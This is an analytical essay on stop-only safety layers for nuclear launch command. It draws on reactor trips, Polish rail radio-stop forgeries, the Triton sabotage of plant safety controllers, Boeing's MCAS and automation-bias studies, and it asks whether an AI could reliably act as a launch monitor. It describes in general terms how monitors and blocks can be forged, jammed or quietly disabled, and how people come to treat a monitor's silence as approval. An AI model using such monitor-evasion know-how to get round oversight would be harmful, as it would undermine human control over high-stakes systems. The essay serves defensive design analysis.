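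Each of the nine reactors shut down safely, but the grid lost the roughly 8,200 megawatts they had been generating. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no evidence that the shutdowns started the blackout or spread it more than expected from the plants' designs. They did slow the recovery, because a nuclear plant cannot restart without outside power, and the nine took three to eight days to reconnect to the grid. Eight of them had to run their safety equipment on emergency diesel generators for part of the outage.

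Some reactors in Ontario could reduce their power and keep running instead of shutting down. Of the 11 reactors there that shut down or reduced power, four were back on the grid within six hours, and the others took between three and 11 days. Where a reactor can safely run at lower power, limiting its power preserves much more than stopping it.

Protective stops can also help cause a blackout, because disconnecting one generator to protect it can put more strain on the others. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's electricity grid operators, the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had many interacting causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Voltage rose quickly, and generators disconnected in a cascade.

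If separate blocks on individual missiles relied on the same warning data, they could all act at once, as the nine reactors did, even with each block working as designed.

### Stops that people cause on purpose

Polish railways use a signal called radio-stop, which makes trains within range apply their emergency brakes. In August 2023, somebody began sending it without authority. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that false signals on 29 August had stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions by early afternoon, with an average delay of seven minutes. That adds up to about three hours of delay. The network's operator said the passengers had been in no danger.

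Two days earlier, police had arrested two men over similar signals, and Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that one was a serving police officer. Railway staff reportedly also heard the Russian national anthem over their radios, and Poland's security agency investigated. But Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) cites a cybersecurity website's view that the incidents were probably a prank. False signals were already common. The rail regulator recorded about 500 in a typical year, and its report for 2018 mentioned thieves who stopped freight trains to steal fuel or gravel.

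The stops caused so little disruption because staff could quickly undo them. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, the network's head at the time explained that the driver and dispatcher check with each other whether the signal was real, and the trains move on within a few minutes.

A wider and longer stop does more damage. On 17 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a failure of electronic traffic control disabled 19 Polish control centres. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* reports that the railways withdrew 457 trains and that another 1,328 ran late, often by more than two hours. This was an equipment failure, but an enemy trying to slow troops or refugees would want much the same result.

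Zubrzycka-Wasil, who works for Poland's Supreme Audit Office, also describes a case in which a supplier allegedly built stops into its trains. A maintenance company could not restart seemingly working trains after servicing them, so it hired hackers to examine the software. The hackers found signs that the manufacturer, which had lost the maintenance contract, might have programmed false faults. One would immobilise a train that spent more than ten days at certain locations, which matched competitors' workshops. The manufacturer has denied tampering with the trains. If the allegation is true, a defence against outsiders would not have helped, because the stop was already in the software when the trains arrived.

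American freight trains carry a device on the last car that reports to the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear. This makes trains safer, because a blocked brake pipe can keep the driver's command from reaching the rear cars. In July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the radio link between the two ends of the train had weak authentication. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an attacker could send false brake commands and either stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no such attack and said that nobody could carry one out remotely. According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known of the problem for 20 years.

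The same weakness could therefore produce both a false stop and a missed one. The 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia could also have done both. Intruders had put malicious software, later named Triton, into the plant's safety controllers, which shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. The plant stopped unexpectedly in June and again in August. Engineers did not realise that an attack had caused the first stop, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. In 2022 American prosecutors made public charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack.

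Nobody was hurt at the plant, and the intruders probably stopped it by accident. Investigators thought the intruders had set off one of the safety system's internal checks while trying to gain control of it. If they had succeeded, they could have switched off the protection without anyone noticing, and an ordinary upset or a second attack could then have caused an explosion. The unwanted stops led to their discovery. A petrochemical plant is reasonably safe when stopped, so its designers could let the controllers shut it down whenever something seemed wrong with their own software. Designers of a nuclear layer could not choose that rule so easily, because an enemy could then trigger a stop just by making something seem wrong.

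### Easy to trigger or hard to forge

A stop signal is most useful if anyone who sees danger can send it at once. Each check against forgery adds a way for a genuine signal to fail, for instance if the sender has an old code or the train has an older radio.

Poland has been trying to make its signal harder to forge without losing the ability to stop trains. The infrastructure ministry wrote to parliament that the network's operator would study a modified signal that is harder to imitate, and was replacing 500 old radio sets with models that could use it (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). A digital radio system would let the operator encode the signal, which should end the false stops, but the old system has to stay until the digital one is running. The project covers some 13,800 km of line, and the ministry could give no completion date. PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe announced in *Nowe odcinki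 z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) that the digital system would soon cover about 1,500 km. American railways are also working on replacements for their end-of-train devices.

A railway can reasonably keep an insecure signal during such a change. Five hundred false stops at seven minutes each add up to about 58 hours of delay a year across a whole country, while the failure of one genuine signal could mean a collision. In nuclear command, a false stop could be the greater danger. A single forgery might decide a war if it came at the right moment, so a layer would need strong authentication. But an officer who realised that a warning was false would then need the right code, working equipment and perhaps a colleague's consent to send a stop within minutes.

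Authentication also doesn't help when no signal arrives. Under the usual fail-safe rule, losing the signal triggers a stop, so an enemy could block orders by jamming or cutting the link. If a nuclear layer instead let orders through when it lost contact, a mistaken order sent during jamming would pass. Designers would have to choose between these errors, and an enemy who knew their choice could exploit it.

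### A forged block and deterrence

People broadly agree about when a train or a chemical plant is safe, but not about when an unlaunched missile is. If the launch order rested on a false warning, the missile is safest in its silo. If the attack is real, the government that ordered the launch may regard a blocked launch as a failure of its defence. Its enemy would welcome the block in either case.

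The break-even calculation treated wrongful blocks as random. When the losses were equal, the example layer was worth having only if more than about 1.1% of orders were invalid. But an enemy would try to trigger a block just as it attacked. If it had a 20% chance of succeeding, the layer would stop about 21% of valid orders to retaliate against that enemy, and the threshold would rise to about 19%. Exercises would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because an enemy would have no reason to block an exercise order.

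An enemy that could forge a block would still risk retaliation, because it could not fully test the forgery without giving it away. If it had a 20% chance of escaping retaliation, it would still have an 80% chance of suffering it. Few governments would start a war in peacetime on those odds, but in a crisis, an enemy that already expected to be attacked might accept them.

Suspicion could also cause harm. If the defending state thought an enemy had compromised the layer, it might switch the layer off or plan to launch before the enemy could act. Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke have described a related danger in cyber operations against nuclear command. An attacker must keep its cyber capability secret or the target will repair the weakness, so the two sides may enter a crisis with different beliefs about whose forces will work. Each may then stand firm when it would have backed down had it known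 the truth.

### Where a delay is enough

Supporters of a nuclear layer can reply that it need not block anything permanently. A threat to retaliate can deter an attack even if the retaliation would come an hour late. This is a good reply for forces likely to survive the delay.

| Force and posture | One-hour delay | Permanent block |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines hidden at sea | Little harm if orders can still reach them | Prevents the retaliation they exist to guarantee |
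| Bombers already in the air | Little harm while fuel lasts | Prevents their use |
| Mobile launchers spread across the country | Some losses, depending on how well the enemy can find them | Prevents their use |
| Silo missiles planned for launch before an attack lands | Probable loss of most of them | The same, plus any that survive |
| Small land-based force that expects a first strike | Possible loss of the whole force | Loss of the whole force |

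The difference between a delay and a permanent block is clearest in Britain's case. All its nuclear weapons are for submarines, one of which is always at sea. In 1998 the government announced that this submarine would normally be at several days' notice to fire. An hour's delay would hardly affect such a force, but a permanent block on the one submarine could remove the whole deterrent. India says it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, so it too could probably accept a delay for any weapons an enemy was unlikely to find.

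The United States has about 400 missiles in silos and more warheads than that on submarines. A delay could prevent it from launching the silo missiles before they were destroyed, but it would still have a very large force at sea. Some American planners would object even so, because the option to launch in time means an enemy cannot be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos. Losing that option would be a real harm, but a much smaller one than losing all ability to retaliate.

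China's position may be changing. It long kept most of its warheads separate from their missiles, which suggested it could wait before retaliating. It has since built hundreds of silos, and American defence officials believe it is moving towards launch on warning. North Korea seems least able to accept a delay. Its forces are mainly on land, and a 2022 law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy endangers the system that commands them.

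Even for submarines, where the delay occurs matters. If it held up the order in the capital, an attack could destroy the capital or its transmitters before the order left. If the order went out at once and the submarine's crew waited an hour before carrying it out, destroying the capital during that hour would not stop the retaliation. The government could still cancel a mistaken order in that time, but only if its communications worked. The delay's total length would also need a limit, because an enemy who could restart a one-hour delay every hour could block retaliation permanently.

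A partial block could reduce the danger further. Suppose a state has 400 warheads in silos and 480 on submarines at sea, and blocks only the silos. An enemy who forged the block could not prevent the submarines from retaliating. This would also put the strictest protection where the pressure to act on an unconfirmed warning is greatest, since submarines don't have to launch before an attack lands. But a leader who believed a false warning could still order the submarines to fire, so submarine launches would need a delay as well.

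None of this would do much for a state whose few weapons are all on land and within reach of a first strike. Until it made them harder to find or destroy, even a short automatic delay would be too risky, and an enemy might gain almost as much from forging a delay as from forging a block.

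## How do stop-only layers gain further powers?

A layer that at first can only impose a short delay or a narrow block may later gain further powers. Engineers can widen its authority, build automatic operation on top of it, or add functions that start actions. Even without any change to the equipment, people can begin to treat the absence of a stop as approval.

### MCAS

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that pushes the nose of a 737 MAX airliner down so that the aircraft handles acceptably near a stall. It moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by itself, so it was never strictly stop-only. It began as a narrow function for conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, but Boeing made it much more powerful about a year before the aircraft was certified.

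The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. The early design worked only at higher speeds, could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and required both a high G-force and a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An aircraft can stall at low speed without a high G-force, so that condition could no longer serve as a second check.

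The stabilizer could physically move 4.2 degrees nose-down. MCAS would have needed seven uncorrected activations to reach that limit at 0.6 degrees each, but it needed only two at 2.5 degrees each. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down again and again until the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On the same aircraft's previous flight, MCAS had activated 12 times before the crew switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after MCAS activated repeatedly, killing 157 people.

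Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment after widening MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety analyses that depended on that assessment and that nobody had presented MCAS to the regulator as one complete function. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category that allows up to one such failure in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" rating would have allowed only one in 10 million and would normally have required a second sensor. The lower rating depended on pilots responding quickly, but in an early simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic".

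In 2013 Boeing staff also decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing maintains that it told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the wider version many times. This seems partly true. According to AIN (2020), an aviation news service, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, while key certification engineers said they did not.

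Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for a military tanker, and after the crashes it gave the airliner similar safeguards.

| Version | Angle sensors used | Activations | How pilots can overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KC-46 tanker | At least two | Once per event | Pull back on the stick |
| 737 MAX as first certified | One | Repeated | Counter each movement, or switch off the stabilizer motor |
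| 737 MAX after the redesign | Two, which must agree to within 5.5 degrees | Once per event | Pull back on the control column |

### Automatic driving

Train protection equipment already holds most of the information a computer needs to drive a train. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since the line opened in 1968. The line's original designers kept the safety signals separate from the driving commands. Codes sent continuously through the rails indicated whether a train could run safely, and the emergency brake came on if the train stopped receiving them. Other signals, at fixed spots, made the train coast or slow for a station.

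Newer railways keep a similar separation. In 2018 Thameslink trains in central London became the first on a main line to combine automatic driving with ETCS. One computer drives the train and another supervises. The driving software can meet a lower safety standard because ETCS will brake the train if that software goes wrong, but ETCS still cannot make the train move.

The driving computer nevertheless depends on the protection system's information. A cautious human driver may stay well below a speed limit, but an automatic one normally uses it as a target speed. At Fort Totten, the protection system wrongly showed the track as clear, and the driving computer accelerated the train in response, though a person following the same display might have done so too. After the accident, the Washington Metro had people drive its trains for 15 years, and it began returning to automatic driving in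 December 2024.

A stop-only nuclear layer that checked codes, targets and warnings would hold much of the information that an automatic launch system needs. The two would stay separate only as long as nobody decided to connect them.

### Protection that starts pumps

After a reactor trips, its fuel still needs cooling, and after a large leak operators may be too slow to provide it. Reactors therefore have an engineered safety features actuation system, which automatically starts emergency cooling pumps and diesel generators and closes valves to keep radioactive material inside the containment building. At many Westinghouse reactors, the same logic cabinets handle both the trip and these functions.

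A protection system that can start equipment can cause harm in new ways. Pumps that run when they aren't needed can overfill the cooling system and force water through valves meant for steam. If one of those valves sticks open, the pumps have helped cause the kind of leak they are meant to counter. Designers also had to reconsider the fail-safe rule, under which losing power trips the reactor. In Westinghouse plants, the channels that call for containment spray, which drenches the inside of the building, need power to do so. Otherwise an electrical fault could start the spray.

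The power to start equipment is still useful. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and the emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the flow, and about half the core melted.

A nuclear layer could gain such functions for equally good reasons. A state that has just blocked its own launch may need to protect its forces while people investigate, so designers might have the layer send bombers into the air or move mobile launchers out of their bases. An enemy could easily mistake either move for preparations to attack.

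### When a monitor stays quiet

*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains that psychologists use "reliance" to mean trusting that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. Skitka measured how strong this reliance can be in an experiment for NASA, described in *Automation*. Eighty students completed a simulated flight, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced when something needed a response. Skitka told them the aid sometimes failed but the gauges were always right.

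The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or about 41%, while students without an aid missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid estimated its reliability at about 81%, below the actual 94%, so excessive trust does not explain the difference. They still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100, compared with 84 for the others.

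Whether such a monitor helps depends on how much people relax. Let $m_0$ be the share of problems that people miss when they work alone, and $m_1$ the share of unflagged problems they miss when a monitor is also watching. If the monitor flags a share $c$ of all problems, and people respond to every flag, it reduces missed problems only if

$$(1-c)\,m_1 < m_0$$

With Skitka's figures, the monitor has to flag more than about 93% of problems. The example layer from the break-even calculation caught 90% of invalid orders. If officers behaved like these students, about 4.1% of invalid orders would get past both the layer and the officers, whereas officers alone would miss only 3%. (This assumes that the problems the monitor misses are no harder for people than the rest.)

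If a monitor catches more problems than people did by themselves, people can become less vigilant without more problems being missed than before. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* describes doctors using AI to review images from a swallowed camera. The doctors found no lesion that the AI had not flagged, which suggests that they had mostly stopped searching for themselves. But they missed only 18 of 1,550 lesions with the AI, compared with 211 without it.

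Specialists also become less vigilant when they rely on software. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of mammograms on which detection software had missed a cancer. Readers recognised cancer in 46% of these cases without the software and in 21% with it. In their own experiment, Bernstein and colleagues labelled some X-rays showing lung cancer "normal" and told radiologists that the label came from an AI. The radiologists missed between 20.7% and 33.0% of these cancers, depending on how the results were presented, up from 2.7%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had only five radiologists and four such images. An explicit "normal" label is also more reassuring than the absence of an alert.

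Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009) that "complacency" is too simple an explanation. People may search less thoroughly or need stronger evidence before acting on something the computer has not marked. In their study of mammogram software, some readers missed more with the software, even though users said they distrusted it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, readers with AI support spent 38% less time on each examination, and their sensitivity to cancer fell by 7%.

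A second person may not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation did not flag. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but did not reduce these omissions. This is a concern for nuclear forces, which rely heavily on two people checking each other.

However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected an AI's wrong first opinion more readily than a person's. There is little military evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public, but it tested only whether people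 followed wrong advice and could not measure what they missed when the system gave no advice.

### What kept reactor and railway protection narrow

Reactor trips and train protection have kept the same basic job for decades, despite what engineers have built around them. The most dependable limit on such a layer's powers is physical. A reactor's trip breakers can only cut power, so no signal sent to them can lift a rod out of the core. A trainstop has no connection to the train's motor. The early limit on MCAS, by contrast, was a number in software, and the motor that software controlled could move the stabilizer much further, so Boeing could quadruple MCAS's authority without fitting a stronger part.

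Like a reactor trip breaker, a switch that can only break a launch circuit could stop a launch but not start one. If the stop function were instead a program on the network that carries launch orders, someone could later give it permission to send them.

Separate hardware gives a weaker form of the same protection. Changing the driving software on a Thameslink train doesn't change what ETCS can do, and reactor designers separate protection from control for a similar reason.

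Independent regulators can also object when a layer's powers grow. The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of respondents reported perceiving potential "undue pressure". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, though it did not regard delegation itself as unsafe. For the redesign, the FAA convened a board of outside specialists and its own experts who had not worked on the original certification, as FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes. According to FAA (2021), the agency also made every finding of compliance on the MCAS changes itself.

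A regulator can do little if the safety analysis describes an earlier version of the system. American rules require a reactor's owner to assess each proposed change against the plant's existing safety analysis, and to get NRC approval first if the change could create a new type of accident. For the redesigned MCAS, Boeing analysed the whole function together with the systems it connects to. The FAA concluded that no failure would require immediate action or exceptional skill from the pilots.

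Reactors and railways usually had several of these restraints at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. They also faced less pressure to expand the trip itself, since a train or reactor in trouble usually needs to stop. None of the restraints prevents people from becoming less vigilant when the layer does not intervene, because that changes their behaviour and not the layer.

### When "not blocked" means "approved"

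If a stop-only layer checks just the codes on a launch order, it will let through an order that has valid codes but is based on a false satellite warning. An officer who doubts the warning may take the fact that the order wasn't stopped as confirmation of the warning, even though the layer never checked it.

When the layer lets an order through, that can be evidence that the order is valid. If 10% of orders are invalid, only about 1.1% of those that the example layer lets through are invalid, so the officer could reasonably worry less about them. But if the layer cannot recognise orders based on false warnings, its letting an order through is almost no evidence that the warning behind it is true. The officer therefore needs to know which errors the layer can catch, because a single overall accuracy figure could badly mislead him.

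A stop-only layer could influence a leader's decision if an adviser argued for launching because the layer had not blocked it. Anyone urging delay might then have to explain why they knew better. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed the AI's false "abnormal" results 86.0% of the time when they believed the results would be kept in the patient's file, and 80.5% when they believed they would not. An officer may be similarly reluctant to disagree with a recorded result.

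Commanders might also formally reduce human checks because the layer exists. Strategic Air Command did this in the Minuteman force when it relied on a new code lock to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. The lock blocked launches by a crew without the code, so the change was defensible. A layer that judged warnings would be much less certain, but commanders might still use it to justify fewer reviewers or a shorter conference before launch.

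The layer would then affect whether weapons are launched, even though it could not launch them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. A rule that only people may start a launch therefore does not by itself preserve their judgment.

The danger is greatest if people already catch nearly all mistaken warnings, as the lack of any launch since 1945 might suggest. If people would miss one in 100 mistaken warnings without a layer, but 40% of those that a layer failed to flag, the layer would have to catch more than 97.5% of them to reduce the number of mistaken launches. If the lack of launches is mostly due to luck, a much less accurate layer could still help.

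Designers could make people less likely to take the layer's silence as approval by leaving out any green light and stating exactly what the layer has not assessed. These measures may not be enough. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that letting an AI withhold some predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives.

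Another remedy is to have officers record their own judgment before they see the layer's result. The mammogram software that Alberdi and colleagues studied came with a similar rule. Readers who had decided to recall a patient were not supposed to change that decision after seeing the computer's prompts. But the researchers suggest that a reader may put off a doubtful recall until the prompts appear, and an officer who knows a layer will check the order next could do the same.

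To measure how far officers relax when the layer is present, planners could occasionally include an invalid order in an exercise, have the layer pass it, and compare how often crews question it with and without the layer. Commanders would probably resist, because a crew that has learned to expect invalid orders may hesitate over a valid one.

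## Can an AI be the monitor instead of the thing monitored?

An AI can act as a monitor, but engineers do not yet have a good way to show that it would be reliable enough to block a launch order. In runtime assurance, engineers use a simple monitor they have verified to limit a complex controller they have not verified. An AI block on nuclear use would reverse this, because the monitor would be the complex, unproven part and would limit officers who follow fixed written procedures.

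The Simplex guarantee holds whatever the advanced controller does, but only if the monitor works. Nobody can establish that an AI monitor works. An AI that can only break the launch circuit still cannot start a launch, however badly it fails, but nothing in the design limits how often it blocks a proper order.

### Four things a monitor might check

Whether a block needs AI at all depends on what it has to check.

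| Check | Does it need AI? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the order authentic? | No | Stolen or lost codes |
| Did people follow the procedure? | Rarely | Steps that consist of conversation |
| Does the warning come from a faulty sensor or an exercise? | Only for faults that nobody has described | New kinds of fault |
| Is the attack real? | Probably, if software is to judge this at all | No real nuclear missile attack to learn from |

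Conventional software can check a launch code exactly, so an AI would only add errors to a check that has almost none. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggests using AI to recognise the people who are allowed near the weapons, for example by the way they walk. Mistakes there are easier to correct, because a guard can clear someone wrongly rejected at a gate in a few minutes. A president rejected because stress had changed their voice or movements might not have that long.

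Rules can also check most of the procedure, such as whether two officers have confirmed an order and whether it refers to an approved plan. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, concludes that if designers can work out the correct decision for any input, conventional software or hardware is likely to be the better choice. An AI might help with less clearly defined steps, such as judging from a conference call whether anyone told the president that a warning was unconfirmed. But it would be simpler to make an adviser record a yes or no before the order could go out.

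A rule-based program can check that each warning message carries a valid digital signature from its sensor, that its time stamp is current, and that nobody has marked the data as an exercise. An AI could also look for faults that nobody has defined, such as a slow change in a satellite's background noise.

Judging whether an attack is real is much harder, because the evidence may be incomplete and the enemy may be trying to deceive. Lin considers AI riskier where there is no clear right answer to test it against, and gives judgments about intent as an example.

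### The training tape of 1979

In November 1979 somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported a Soviet missile attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles.

Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the simulated attack as real. A realistic training tape contains the same data that sensors would report in a real attack, so recognising the mistake required other information. If the president had ordered a launch, an AI that could block it but relied on the same data would have let the order through.

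Whether an AI can be the monitor depends on where it gets its data. The tape put false data into one computer but did not affect the sensors. An AI that relied on that computer would have had no sign of the mistake, while one with its own link to each sensor station could have detected that the computer and the sensors disagreed. A much simpler program could also have compared them, so the incident supports using independent data more than it supports using AI.

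An AI could also be far too confident in such a case. A tape or similar mistake can supply false satellite and radar data together. Unless the designers allowed for shared causes, the AI would treat the agreement between the two as much stronger evidence than it was.

Training could make this worse. No state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every real recording from the warning sensors comes from a day without one. A model trained only on these recordings could get every case right by classifying every warning as false. If that model were used to block launches, it would stop every order to retaliate.

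Developers would therefore have to add simulated attacks. But the model might then learn to tell simulated data from recorded data, which could be easier than telling an attack from a false alarm. Such a model would classify a training tape as an attack because the tape was simulated, and it might dismiss a real attack because the data came from real sensors. Developers can reduce this risk by also simulating quiet days and false alarms, but they have no data from a real attack to check whether this worked.

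### Why testing is not enough

Engineers could easily test an AI monitor on millions of simulated orders, but making the orders realistic would be hard. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why relying on tests is a bigger problem for AI than for conventional software.

If a system has run for $n$ hours without failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, they can give it only about an even chance of running for another $n$ hours without failing. Tests alone therefore cannot show in a reasonable time that a failure rate is very low. For conventional software, engineers overcome this limit by also examining the design. If they are 95% confident that a program contains no faults, $n$ hours of failure-free testing can support a prediction of about $10n$ more failure-free hours.

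This shortcut does not work for a neural network. Training sets its millions or billions of internal values, and nobody can yet explain from those values why the network will behave correctly in every case. Adelard adds that retraining can change an AI's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the new data, so testers have to repeat much of their work. A nuclear monitor would probably need retraining and retesting whenever an enemy deployed a new kind of missile or its own side replaced a satellite.

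Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards. This works well for an AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a boundary, because a conventional navigation system can locate the drone and turn it back. It works less well for a self-driving car, because the guard must also recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, which usually takes AI. A monitor that judges whether an attack is real has the same problem as the car's guard.

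An Uber test car's fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 illustrates the difficulty. The car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unidentified object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. The car had three types of sensor, but its method for combining their data was poor. Bloomfield and Rushby write that better methods are now in use, but that nobody knows how to assure their behaviour. A nuclear monitor would likewise have to combine satellite and radar data, and its designers would have far fewer real cases to learn from.

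A second AI with different sensors and training would probably help, but engineers could not show by how much, since some situations are hard for both AIs. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend using such systems only as a middle layer. Nuclear power stations do something similar with conventional equipment. A limitation system keeps the reactor within bounds while it runs, and a separate shutdown system acts if that fails. In a car, an AI safety layer could handle most hazards smoothly, with a simple emergency brake as backup. The safety claim would depend on the brake, so the AI would only need to make hard braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

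This arrangement does not transfer directly to nuclear command, because a simple brake behind the AI would not prevent wrongful blocks. The outer layer would have to limit the AI's power to stop. For example, a timer could end any AI block after ten minutes and prevent a second block on the same order. A simple device that engineers could verify would again be limiting a complex one. But even ten minutes could be too long for silo missiles under attack.

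### What nuclear regulators accept

Reactor protection systems act automatically, but they follow fixed rules. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) treat AI in this role very differently. They sort uses of AI into four categories and put "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms" in the riskiest, where a failure could significantly affect safety and people may have no time to check the output before it takes effect.

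The regulators advised using the simplest suitable technology. They knew of no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail, and they thought testing alone could not give significant assurance for most AI systems. They also pointed out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits they work with and readily notice when one malfunctions, which nobody can do with a neural network.

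The paper sets no formal requirements, and it allows that AI may be acceptable where a more robust system limits the consequences of the AI's failure.

The regulators have become better prepared to assess AI since 2024, but they show little sign of being ready to rely on it for protection. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that an American review found the existing regulations "fairly flexible enough", although it was harder to say how to verify that an AI's decisions were explainable. The NRC was still discussing regulatory and technical questions about AI at a public workshop in September 2026.

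Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, worked with companies on two uses of AI to interpret images. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing rules. It also noted that few nuclear installations use AI in operation, particularly for safety-related functions. The project aimed to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and more serious consequences.

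Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) lists an AI trip function, with a conventional system or an operator as backup, among possible future applications. Another possibility is a simpler, more explainable AI that can veto a complex one. But according to the study, the industry is early in the first of three phases, and critical systems belong to the third, which is expected to take three to ten years.

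If a nuclear force copied the AI trip function, it would have a backup against missed stops but none against false stops, which matter more to its deterrent.

Designers sometimes add a detector meant to recognise when an AI is receiving data unlike its training data. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such a detector, which depends on the same training data. It also warns against treating an AI's confidence score as a probability. A monitor that reported "99% certain" during an unprecedented crisis may therefore not be right 99% of the time.

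### Right once, or right every time

AI models now prove major mathematical theorems, yet they still sometimes make mistakes on tasks most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants of the same task.

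On a single try, the five leading models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the average fell to 86%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

Some drop is inevitable when one error in 16 answers counts as failure. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Asking the same model repeatedly and taking a vote would not correct those errors.

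Among the 12 best models, most question groups that produced any errors produced them on only one of the four variants. A monitor could therefore pass three versions of an attack scenario and fail a fourth that looked much the same to its testers. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one group, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question and made few mistakes on the other three.

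In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that had changed. The 1979 tape could have caused a similar error, because everything about the attack looked familiar except the source of the data.

These rates are not estimates of how often a nuclear monitor would fail, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and about three-quarters of the errors involved misreading images. A model trained for one narrow job might be much more consistent. Individual volunteers answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, less than the leading models scored on the whole set, so the results give little reason to assume that an unaided officer would do better. They are still a good reason to distrust a single accuracy figure.

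### The case for an AI monitor

A fixed rule catches only the problems that someone anticipated. In 1983, the Soviet warning system evidently had no adequate rule for sunlight reflecting off clouds, and it gave a false alarm. Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, which seemed to him an unlikely way to start a nuclear war. An AI could compare a warning with years of satellite images, weather records and reports of enemy movements, and might find a reason for doubt that the rules didn't cover and an officer wouldn't have time to look for.

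Even cautious engineers accept part of this argument. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that more sophisticated perception could detect hazards earlier and allow a less abrupt response. The three regulators expect AI to analyse much more data than conventional methods can. The nuclear industry is also becoming more interested. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project that worked through a mock safety case for using AI to monitor power stations in real time.

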